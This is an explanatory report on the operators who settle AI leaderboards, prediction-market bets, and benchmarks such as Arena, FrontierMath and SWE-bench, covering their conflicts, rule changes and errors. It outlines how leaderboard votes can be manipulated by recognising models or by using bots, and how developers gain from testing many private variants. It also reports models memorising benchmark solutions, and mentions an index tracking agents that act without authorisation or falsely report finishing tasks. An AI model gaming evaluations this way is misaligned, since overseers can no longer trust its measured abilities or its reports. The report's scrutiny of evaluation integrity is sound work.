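# Who settles the score in AI oversight, and what happens when that party fails, is captured or changes its rules

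## Who settles the score, and what does that party control?

Outsiders learn much of what they know about artificial intelligence (AI) from scoring schemes. Leaderboards rank AI models, bounty programmes pay people who find flaws in them, forecasting platforms take bets on how fast they will improve, and auditors check whether developers keep to the law or to their own promises. Each scheme has an operator, which runs it and decides its outcomes, and each of these decisions is a ruling. A contestant is anyone whose result the operator judges, such as an AI developer, a bounty hunter or a trader with an open bet. A relying party is anyone who acts on a ruling without having checked it, as most regulators, investors and ordinary users do most of the time.

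### A bet on a leaderboard score

Polymarket is an online market where people trade on future events. It offers separate bets on whether any AI model will reach given scores on Arena, a public leaderboard, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*, a copy of the listing, shows bets at 1,500, 1,550, 1,600, 1,650 and 1,700, with the 1,500 bet already settled as "Yes". A winning share redeems for $1 and a losing share for nothing, so the price of 26.5 cents at 1,550 implies a probability of about 26.5 per cent. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*, which reproduces the full terms, lists only 378 traders and about $89,000 of trading.

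On Arena, a user types a prompt, two AI models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena then fits a statistical model to the votes to give each AI model a rating. By 22 November 2026, Arena had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527.

By then Polymarket had added bets at 1,510 and 1,520. Under the contract, they settle on the score "with the style control unchecked", but that table, Arena's default, has style control on, so a casual reader might wrongly think both had paid out. Style control corrects for the length and style of answers, so that a model gains less from writing in a way that pleases voters regardless of content. When Arena first applied it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day. The same votes therefore yield two different scores, and whoever drafted the contract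 chose which one settles the bets.

The Arena page is the contract's settlement source, meaning the outside publication that decides its outcome. Polymarket leaves the job of reading the page and reporting the answer to UMA, an optimistic oracle, which is a system that accepts a proposed outcome as true unless someone posts money to dispute it. Under Polymarket's published rules, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the bet settles. A dispute opens another round with a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA's crypto token. The disputes and vote together take four to six days. The voters can also decide that neither answer applies, in which case every share redeems for 50 cents, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*.

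The contract also has a fallback clause, which sets what happens if the named operator or settlement source is no longer available. If the leaderboard is temporarily unavailable, the bet stays open until it comes back. If it is permanently unavailable, the bet resolves to "No". So if Arena closed before any model reached the threshold, everyone holding "No" would win, however good the models were by then. The clause sets no length of time after which an outage counts as permanent. The token holders would presumably decide any dispute over that.

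Polymarket handles the loss of the leaderboard differently in a sister contract on which company's model will be first to reach 1,550. That contract uses the same leaderboard and deadline, but in the copy at Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026*, permanent loss of the leaderboard leads to "another credible source" instead of an automatic "No". If Arena shut down in mid-December, the first contract would settle at once, while the sister contract would need a substitute for a number that only Arena publishes.

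Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ran as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and took its present name and a new web address in January 2026. The contract still uses the old name and address, which does no harm as long as Arena chooses to keep the old address working.

### Six powers

Three parties decide this bet in sequence. Arena produces the score, Polymarket wrote the terms, and UMA's token holders make the final ruling if a dispute reaches them. A party's role can differ between Arena and the bet. An AI developer is a contestant on Arena but has no part in the bet, while Polymarket and its traders are relying parties in relation to Arena. Between them, the three hold six powers: writing the question, deciding who may enter and with what access, holding the evidence, ruling, hearing appeals, and changing or ending the scheme.

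Small choices in the wording of a question can decide who gets paid. In April 2026 Polymarket ran a contract on the "best AI model". According to the terms in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17*, "best" meant first place on Arena, with style control off, at noon Eastern time on a single day, with ties broken by the alphabetical order of the models' names. A rival platform, Kalshi, has a contract on which company will lead the coding table of another leaderboard, LiveBench, at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026. Later revisions of the table don't count. Kalshi offers contracts on nine companies, and all nine pay nothing if any other company comes first. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that a model from Abacus.AI, which has no Kalshi contract, was in fifth place, and that a panel of eight experts gave an unlisted winner a 9.5 per cent chance.

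Admission rules determine which results exist. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, listed only models that other people could already use. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also admits a model that the public can try only on Arena itself, if the developer publicly commits to general release within two weeks. The policy also lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and see those results in private.

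The operator usually also holds the evidence behind its rulings. Arena has published its ranking code and releases "a fraction" of its data, which it regards as enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard. That seems fair for checking the method, since an outsider with part of the votes can see whether the calculation works as described and whether the broad order of models holds up. But the outsider can't use part of the votes to confirm the exact score, which is what a bet on 1,550 depends on.

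Arena's published score, which settles the contract, depends on which votes the company throws out. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. This is sensible, and any open poll needs something like it, but it means the score depends partly on a filter that Arena designed and can adjust.

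A Polymarket trader has much more recourse against a result than a developer has against an Arena score. A trader who thinks a proposed outcome is wrong can post a bond to dispute it, and a second dispute leads to a vote. Polymarket can influence that vote by publishing "additional context" after trading has begun. Voters are supposed to consider this context, but it cannot change the question's basic intent. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*, an unofficial handbook, says Polymarket has sometimes refunded the losing side when it thought a vote had gone against a contract's stated criteria, though the vote stays final on the blockchain. Arena's policy invites developers to send feedback by email or on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the people who read a complaint work for the company that produced the score.

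Finally, the operator can change the scheme or end it. On 12 May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new source, ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into contests between two models. It announced that over the following month it would add such votes going back to March, and that scores might "shift slightly". This was a retroactive change, meaning a new rule that also applies to work done or bets placed under the old one. Arena explained that more votes make rankings steadier, and described the two new biases it had found and corrected. A slight shift can still be worth money to someone whose bet depends on a threshold, since only seven points separated first place from second on 22 November. In 2024 LMSYS promised to involve the community "in deciding any changes in the evaluation process". In the 2026 policy, Arena says only that community feedback drives many of the changes.

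### Who relies on these rulings

A leaderboard operator rules on how well AI models perform, and developers, buyers and investors rely on the ranking. The operator of a bounty programme rules on whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious enough to earn a reward. The finder depends on that ruling for payment, and the public depends on it to give people who look for flaws a reason to report them. A forecasting platform rules on what happened, which determines what its traders are paid, and many people who never trade read its prices as probabilities. An auditor rules on whether a firm has met a standard, for regulators, investors and customers who cannot inspect the firm themselves.

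AI oversight relies on all of these rulings. A law that requires an outside audit of an AI developer is only as good as the auditor's finding. Many developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do at each threshold. These frameworks depend on someone deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A public agency may buy the system at the top of a leaderboard, and officials may plan around a forecast.

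A ruling often reaches these people without its conditions. In October 2026 Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70 per cent chance of having that month's "best AI model", against 23 per cent for Anthropic and under 1 per cent for OpenAI. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) presented these figures to Taiwanese readers as the market's judgement of each company's strength in developing AI. If the October contract had terms like those of the April one, the traders were betting only on which model would have the highest uncorrected score on one website at one moment.

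The prices can be poor evidence. On 24 July 2026, Orrery's tracking page *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least* gave a 64 per cent probability that some model would reach 1,520, but only 43 per cent for 1,510. These figures are inconsistent, because any model that reaches 1,520 has also passed 1,510. The likely cause is thin trading. The visible offers on the 1,520 bet came to about $514, and Orrery warned that the price was unreliable. Someone who quoted the 64 per cent without that warning would be relying on Arena's scoring, Polymarket's wording and a few traders.

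### How trust in an operator breaks

An operator can lose people's trust by failing, being captured or changing its rules. It fails when it gets a ruling wrong or closes. It is captured when its decisions come to serve those it judges or those who pay it. A rule change can break trust even if the operator makes no mistake and favours nobody, because people who trained a model, reported a flaw or placed a bet under one set of terms find that another set applies.

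Wrong or slanted rulings can have different causes that call for different remedies. Some are honest errors. In one small case, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a dataset published by Arena lacked a Gemini model that Arena's website ranked in the top ten. A staff member added the model by hand and promised to look into the automatic update. The operator has no reason to resist correcting errors like this, and they are easy to fix as long as someone outside can see them.

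In September 2025 LMArena started to sell evaluations to businesses, developers and "model labs", the companies whose models it ranks. Having these companies as customers gives LMArena a conflict of interest, whether or not it acts on it. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*. Neither the conflict nor the revenue figure shows that LMArena has altered any score.

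Corruption occurs when someone sells a ruling or knowingly issues a false one. Capture can happen without corruption. An operator that depends on a few large customers may come to write rules that suit them while its staff believe the rules are fair. This makes capture harder to prove than bribery, because there may be no payment to trace, only a pattern across many decisions that each had a plausible reason.

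Simple precautions guard against some of these dangers. A hold-out set consists of test questions or answers that contestants never see, so that someone can check a score independently. Schools keep exam papers locked up for a similar reason, because a pupil who has memorised last year's answers will do well on last year's paper but badly on a new one. LiveBench rewrites its questions at intervals so that models cannot simply recall the answers. The protection lasts only while the questions or answers stay secret. The operator can still leak them or share them with a favoured developer, so it matters who controls access to them.

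Fallback clauses deal with closure, and how well they work depends on their wording. They don't cover an operator that stays in business but changes its method. If Arena changed how it calculates scores in the last week of December, its page would still be available, so the fallback clause in the Polymarket contract would not apply and the new scores would settle the bet.

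## How can a leaderboard operator tilt a ranking without altering a vote?

Arena can change its scores by changing how it calculates them, as it did in May 2026 when it began to count a new kind of vote. It can also change them without altering any vote, by deciding which models users see and how often, when to stop showing a model, who may test a model before release, and which results to publish.

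### From votes to a score

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they win, a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests, which also has uses in sports and video games. Each AI model gets a positive number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

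P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. Under the formula, A should win 2.25/3.25, or about 69 per cent, of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. Arena converts strengths into points on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A leads B by 70 points and C by 141. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by seven points in November 2026, which meant it could be expected to win about 51 votes in 100 against the model in second place.

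Real votes never fit together this neatly, so Arena looks for the set of strengths that makes the votes it has collected most likely. The method works only if the published votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, a chain of contests connects every model to every other, and the models have faced the same kind of test. Arena's decisions affect all three conditions.

### What an outside study found

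*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It combined Arena's public data with about 5,800 contests scraped from the site and some 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, an AI developer.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals and asking Arena why. Cohere stood to gain from a finding against Arena, which is a reason to read the paper with some care. But competing on Arena also gave the authors records that no outsider had. They disclosed the connection, and researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions also signed the paper.

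Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3 per cent. Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but does not in itself raise it. The developer benefits by getting more data. When it runs its own model, every prompt sent to that model passes through its servers, so it learns what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while some 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent between them.

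Arena data could be useful to developers because users repeat prompts: 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the possible gain, researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training material. They compared each version's answers with a Meta model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5 per cent to 42.7 per cent and then 49.9 per cent. The versions trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

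Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI model rather than human voters. That is a fair objection to the paper's headline figure of a 112 per cent gain, which doesn't translate into leaderboard points. The experiment still gives good reason to think that Arena data helps a model more with Arena's kind of question than with others.

Arena also disputed the share of open models, saying that the paper reported 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. Most of the gap arises because the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. In the paper's current version, the two groups together received 38.6 per cent of the data, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena did not deny that it showed some models more often, but said that it favoured the best models, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.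 Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to contests between models that meet often. This corrects the scores for uneven exposure, but the developers whose models appear most still receive the most data.

Arena also decides when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues found that it had cut the appearances of 205 of the 243 models to almost nothing, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena dropped open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones (89 per cent of open-source and 87.8 per cent of open-weight models, against 80 per cent of proprietary models).

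Retiring a model can distort a ranking if the test changes afterwards. The share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left in 2023 would keep a score from when few prompts tested its Russian. "The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and gradually changes the mix of tasks. When one model is removed halfway through, all four end up in different places in the ranking. The simulation uses chosen win rates, so it shows that such an error is possible but not how far it moved Arena's real ranking.

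"The Leaderboard Illusion" drew most attention for its finding about private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, an imperfect method, and invited developers to correct mistakes.

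### Luck and real differences

Suppose a developer enters 50 variants and publishes only the best score. Even if all 50 are copies of the same model, their scores will differ because different users vote on each copy. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error in a model's share of wins is about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point is worth about seven points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 6 points. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy would score about 14 points too high through luck alone.

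| Identical copies entered | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from luck after 1,000 votes each | Gain from luck after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, which is correct because a copy's luck with its first voters does not carry over to later ones. If 3,000 new votes join the first 3,000, the expected excess of 14 points falls to 7, and after 27,000 new votes it is between one and two. But the error is largest at launch, when developers are most likely to advertise their rank.

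Variants usually differ, though. A developer may train several versions of a model, one better at code and another at conversation, and users may really prefer one to the others. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant would score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points would reflect a real difference and about 4 would be luck, so the variant would keep most of its lead in a new round of votes.

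In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the paper's main simulation, Arena criticized the paper for confusing these two effects. The criticism has some merit. One passage in the current version of the paper mentions a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another mentions about 50 points from testing 20. Those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the 6 points that sampling error produces after 3,000 votes. Most of the gain must therefore come from real differences between variants that the authors built into the simulation, or from very small numbers of votes.

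The authors also tested the live leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap is well within the margins of error, about 20 points on each score. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference, but one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

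The main disagreement is about how to interpret real differences in score. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that users benefit when companies release models they like. Singh and colleagues argue that the number of attempts affects the result. If a developer enters 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, its best one will score about 40 points above their average. An equally good developer that enters a single model gets no such gain. New votes would confirm the gap, because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant, but they would not show whether it is also the better model for people with different needs.

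If real differences account for most of the gain, fairness depends on whether every developer has the same chance to test. Arena replied that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that larger companies entered more because they built more. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including models that process images, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. The existing policy evidently had not made that clear, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" found no private variants from academic laboratories. If some developers don't know they may test several variants, those who do can gain an advantage even if Arena never turns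 anyone away.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, Arena's leaderboard included "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a model that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the Llama 4 Maverick the public could download. In a response reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena released more than 2,000 of its contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its policies.

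Meta had earned the score with the experimental version, but anyone who read the ranking could assume it described a model they could use. The votes for the experimental version could all have been honest. More votes would not have solved the problem, because voters might have kept preferring that version.

Arena's rules now address this kind of substitution more directly. As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that publishes a score before general release to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

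The rules on private testing have changed less. Developers may still test variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, suggesting three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither rule. The only stated limit is that private testing is "subject to our system's constraints", which leaves Arena to decide how many variants it can accommodate. If a model is already public, however, Arena will not stop a test once it has started, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

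Arena did adopt a warning label. In its reply to the paper, it had promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025 Arena has instead marked a score as "preliminary" whenever the model was tested anonymously before release. This covers more models than Arena had promised, but the label now stays until there are "enough" new votes, and Arena doesn't specify how many. The label mainly helps with scores that were high by luck, which new votes can correct. A variant that a developer picked because it has a real advantage with Arena's voters will keep that advantage after the label is removed.

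Arena has met another of the study's requests by keeping a public list of the models it retires. Its rules on how often models appear have become less specific. In April 2026, Arena gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of how it might depart from equal treatment. By late October, that example had gone, and the policy allowed adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The rules on data have also become looser. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* let a developer see up to 20 per cent of the votes on its unreleased model. Under the current policy, Arena shares conversation data with these developers and sets no upper limit.

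### Contestants as customers

Arena had no paid evaluation service when Singh and colleagues collected their data. It became a company in April 2025 and announced $100 million from investors in May, when it promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By October its valuation had reached $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026.

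This business therefore can't have caused the uneven treatment described in the study. The study suggested that the unevenness may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large developers. Even when it charged no one, Arena needed the leading companies' models, because few people would visit a leaderboard without them.

Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral. Developers want a good rank because people trust the ranking, and companies buy Arena's evaluations for the same reason. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the market research firm Sacra argues that the business works only if customers believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard. If Arena were caught selling a rank to one customer, it could lose the others.

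That reasoning is strongest against crude fraud, such as adding false votes. It is weaker against capture, and Arena's pricing may add to the pressure. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied customer can presumably cut its spending quickly. The same article reports that Yupp, the only other startup with a crowdsourced ranking of this kind, closed in March 2026, which leaves people who distrust Arena without a close substitute.

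Two recent changes show how hard it would be to detect favouritism. Arena also ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and scores them partly on their behaviour instead of on votes. One of these scores, "Steerability", used to measure whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. On 30 September 2026, Arena redefined it to also give agents credit for needing no correction. Two weeks later, it changed how it counts command-line errors and reported that many models had shifted as a result. It announced that it would apply both changes retroactively by recalculating past scores.

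Both changes seem sensible. An agent that makes no mistakes should not score worse than one that makes many and fixes them. Arena also noted that the old Steerability score had missed an advantage of the newest leading models. The makers of those models are the kind of company that buys Arena's evaluations, though nothing suggests that this commercial interest influenced the decision. To find out whether Arena favours its customers, an outsider would need to compare many such changes with a list of who pays Arena and how much.

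Arena now ranks models on safety as well, which raises the stakes. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks whether agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task. Several OpenAI models led the first ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presented itself at the time as the neutral third party the world needs.

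### Bets and false votes

Bets on Arena's scores give people outside the AI industry a reason to interfere with them. One Polymarket contract, on whether xAI would have the best model at the end of November 2025, attracted 1,302 traders and $514,000 of trading, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model*. The security company Castle points out in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that a trader with no connection to Arena or the model's developer can profit from inflating a model's rank.

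Arena hides the models' names until the user votes, but an attacker who can recognise a model from its answers can vote for it every time it appears. Researchers at Google, Berkeley and other institutions tested such attacks on an offline copy of the leaderboard in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Without defences such as bot detection, about a thousand votes were enough to raise a chosen model's ranking or lower its rivals'.

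Winning a bet on the ranking may take even fewer votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 400 extra wins would add seven points to the score of a model with 20,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, if Arena counted them all. The attacker would have to go through many more than 400 contests, because Arena chooses which models appear. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena tells developers the code names of their own models and when testing begins, which might make it easier for a developer's employee to vote for them.

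The researchers behind the attack worked with Arena's developers on defences, including login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a user tries to get a model to reveal its identity. Its changelog records no attack by a trader, and describes its filter on anomalous voters as a way to remove "arbitrary" votes. People who bet on the rankings have a plausible motive to manipulate them, and the method has been tested, but there is no known case of a trader using it.

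A bet can also depend on decisions that Arena makes for other reasons. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi's December 2026 contract on the top model breaks ties in rank by higher score, then by number of votes. Arena chooses how often to show each model, which affects how many votes the model collects. If two models tied on both rank and score, that choice could decide who gets paid.

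## What happens when a contestant funds or owns the test, and the test turns out to be wrong?

Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, but it owns its leaderboard and collects the votes itself. OpenAI was much more closely tied to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that developers and forecasters use to measure AI progress. OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems and could read most of the answers, while its own models competed on them. In 2026, 42 per cent of the problems turned out to contain errors.

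### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of maths problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours, and the best models of the time solved under 2 per cent of them. A model answers each problem by submitting a short program, and a grader compares the program's output with a stored answer. Epoch kept almost all the problems unpublished so that models could not learn them in training.

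On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and it did not explain who could see the answers until January 2025, when it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

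The contract also let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of its role. Epoch asked to disclose it before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Until then, anyone who read that the problems were secret could reasonably assume that no AI developer had them.

Many of the mathematicians assumed the same. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them and didn't name the company. Critics objected that some contributors would have refused to take part if they had known. Epoch said that a benchmark this large is expensive to build and that it had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. It admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to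 tell contributors, and promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding the work and who could access the data.

Epoch also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders had no clear way to check whether OpenAI had kept it. A developer can also gain from a test without training on it. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can compare many experimental versions of a model and continue with the ones that do best, much as Meta could with its private variants on Arena. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath.

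### The hold-out set

If a model does much better on problems whose answers its developer has than on similar problems whose answers the developer doesn't have, the developer has probably used the answers in some way. Epoch planned to use the 50 hold-out problems for this comparison, but it was still finalising them in January, a month after OpenAI announced o3's score of 25 per cent. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that it had not yet verified the score, though he personally believed it.

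Even a finished hold-out set of this size can detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model scores about 25 per cent on both the 50 hold-out problems and the other 250. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067

so a gap of up to about 13 percentage points could easily be luck. OpenAI was also due to receive the text of the 50 problems, though not their solutions. It could not have copied Epoch's answers, but it could have paid mathematicians to work them out.

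Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that it completed in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25 per cent) and three of those OpenAI had (11 per cent) at least once. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the results give no sign that access helped.

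Outsiders also struggled to interpret the scores that OpenAI measured itself. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32 per cent for the small model o3-mini with Epoch AI's figure of 11 per cent. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers innocent explanations for such gaps. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. A model's "FrontierMath score" could therefore refer to very different tests.

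### Errors in 147 problems

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. After human reviewers had checked them, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of problems corrected and removed:

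| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI had expected far fewer faulty problems. In an early check, it had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. If 42 per cent of the problems were faulty, a second review that caught every error should have found about 8 in 20. Chance could hardly explain that gap, so either the reviewers missed most of the errors or the problems added later were faulty much more often.

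The low error estimate affected other work. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. It concluded that about 20 per cent of problems were probably too hard for current models. At that point, all the models together had solved 57 per cent, almost exactly the share of Tiers 1–3 later found to have no errors. The match may be a coincidence, since a model could still get credit on some of the faulty problems. But some problems that seemed too hard for the models may have counted as unsolved because the answer key was wrong.

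Scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. Suppose, for example, that one model can solve 80 per cent of sound problems and a rival can solve 70 per cent, but neither gets credit for the 42 per cent that are faulty. They would score about 46 and 41 per cent. Correcting every problem would raise both scores by around 30 points and leave the order unchanged. The errors would matter little to a reader comparing the two models, but could badly mislead one who wanted to know whether a model had passed 60 per cent.

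### A coding test curated by a contestant

OpenAI chose the tasks in the version of SWE-bench that became standard, though others created the original coding test, released in 2023. In each task, a model receives a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the change. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's safety framework, in which skill at software engineering was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models. OpenAI therefore relied on results from a test that it had curated and competed on.

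In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the task described only one.

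The 59.4 per cent error rate covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it had picked from those a strong model often failed. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 per cent and now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one, it recalled which software release had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the task did not explicitly mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Overly strict tests lower scores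 and memorised solutions raise them, so nobody could tell from a score alone how good a model was.

OpenAI had a possible motive to retire the test. Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. But the tasks and tests are public, so Anthropic or anyone else can check OpenAI's examples, and OpenAI reported memorisation by its own model as well as its rivals'. METR also found errors in the other direction. Many AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept when reviewed by the standards of a project's maintainers.

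### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Scale AI, which made the test, supplies data for training and testing AI models. Scale also had a tie to a contestant, Meta, which agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14 billion for 49 per cent of the company.

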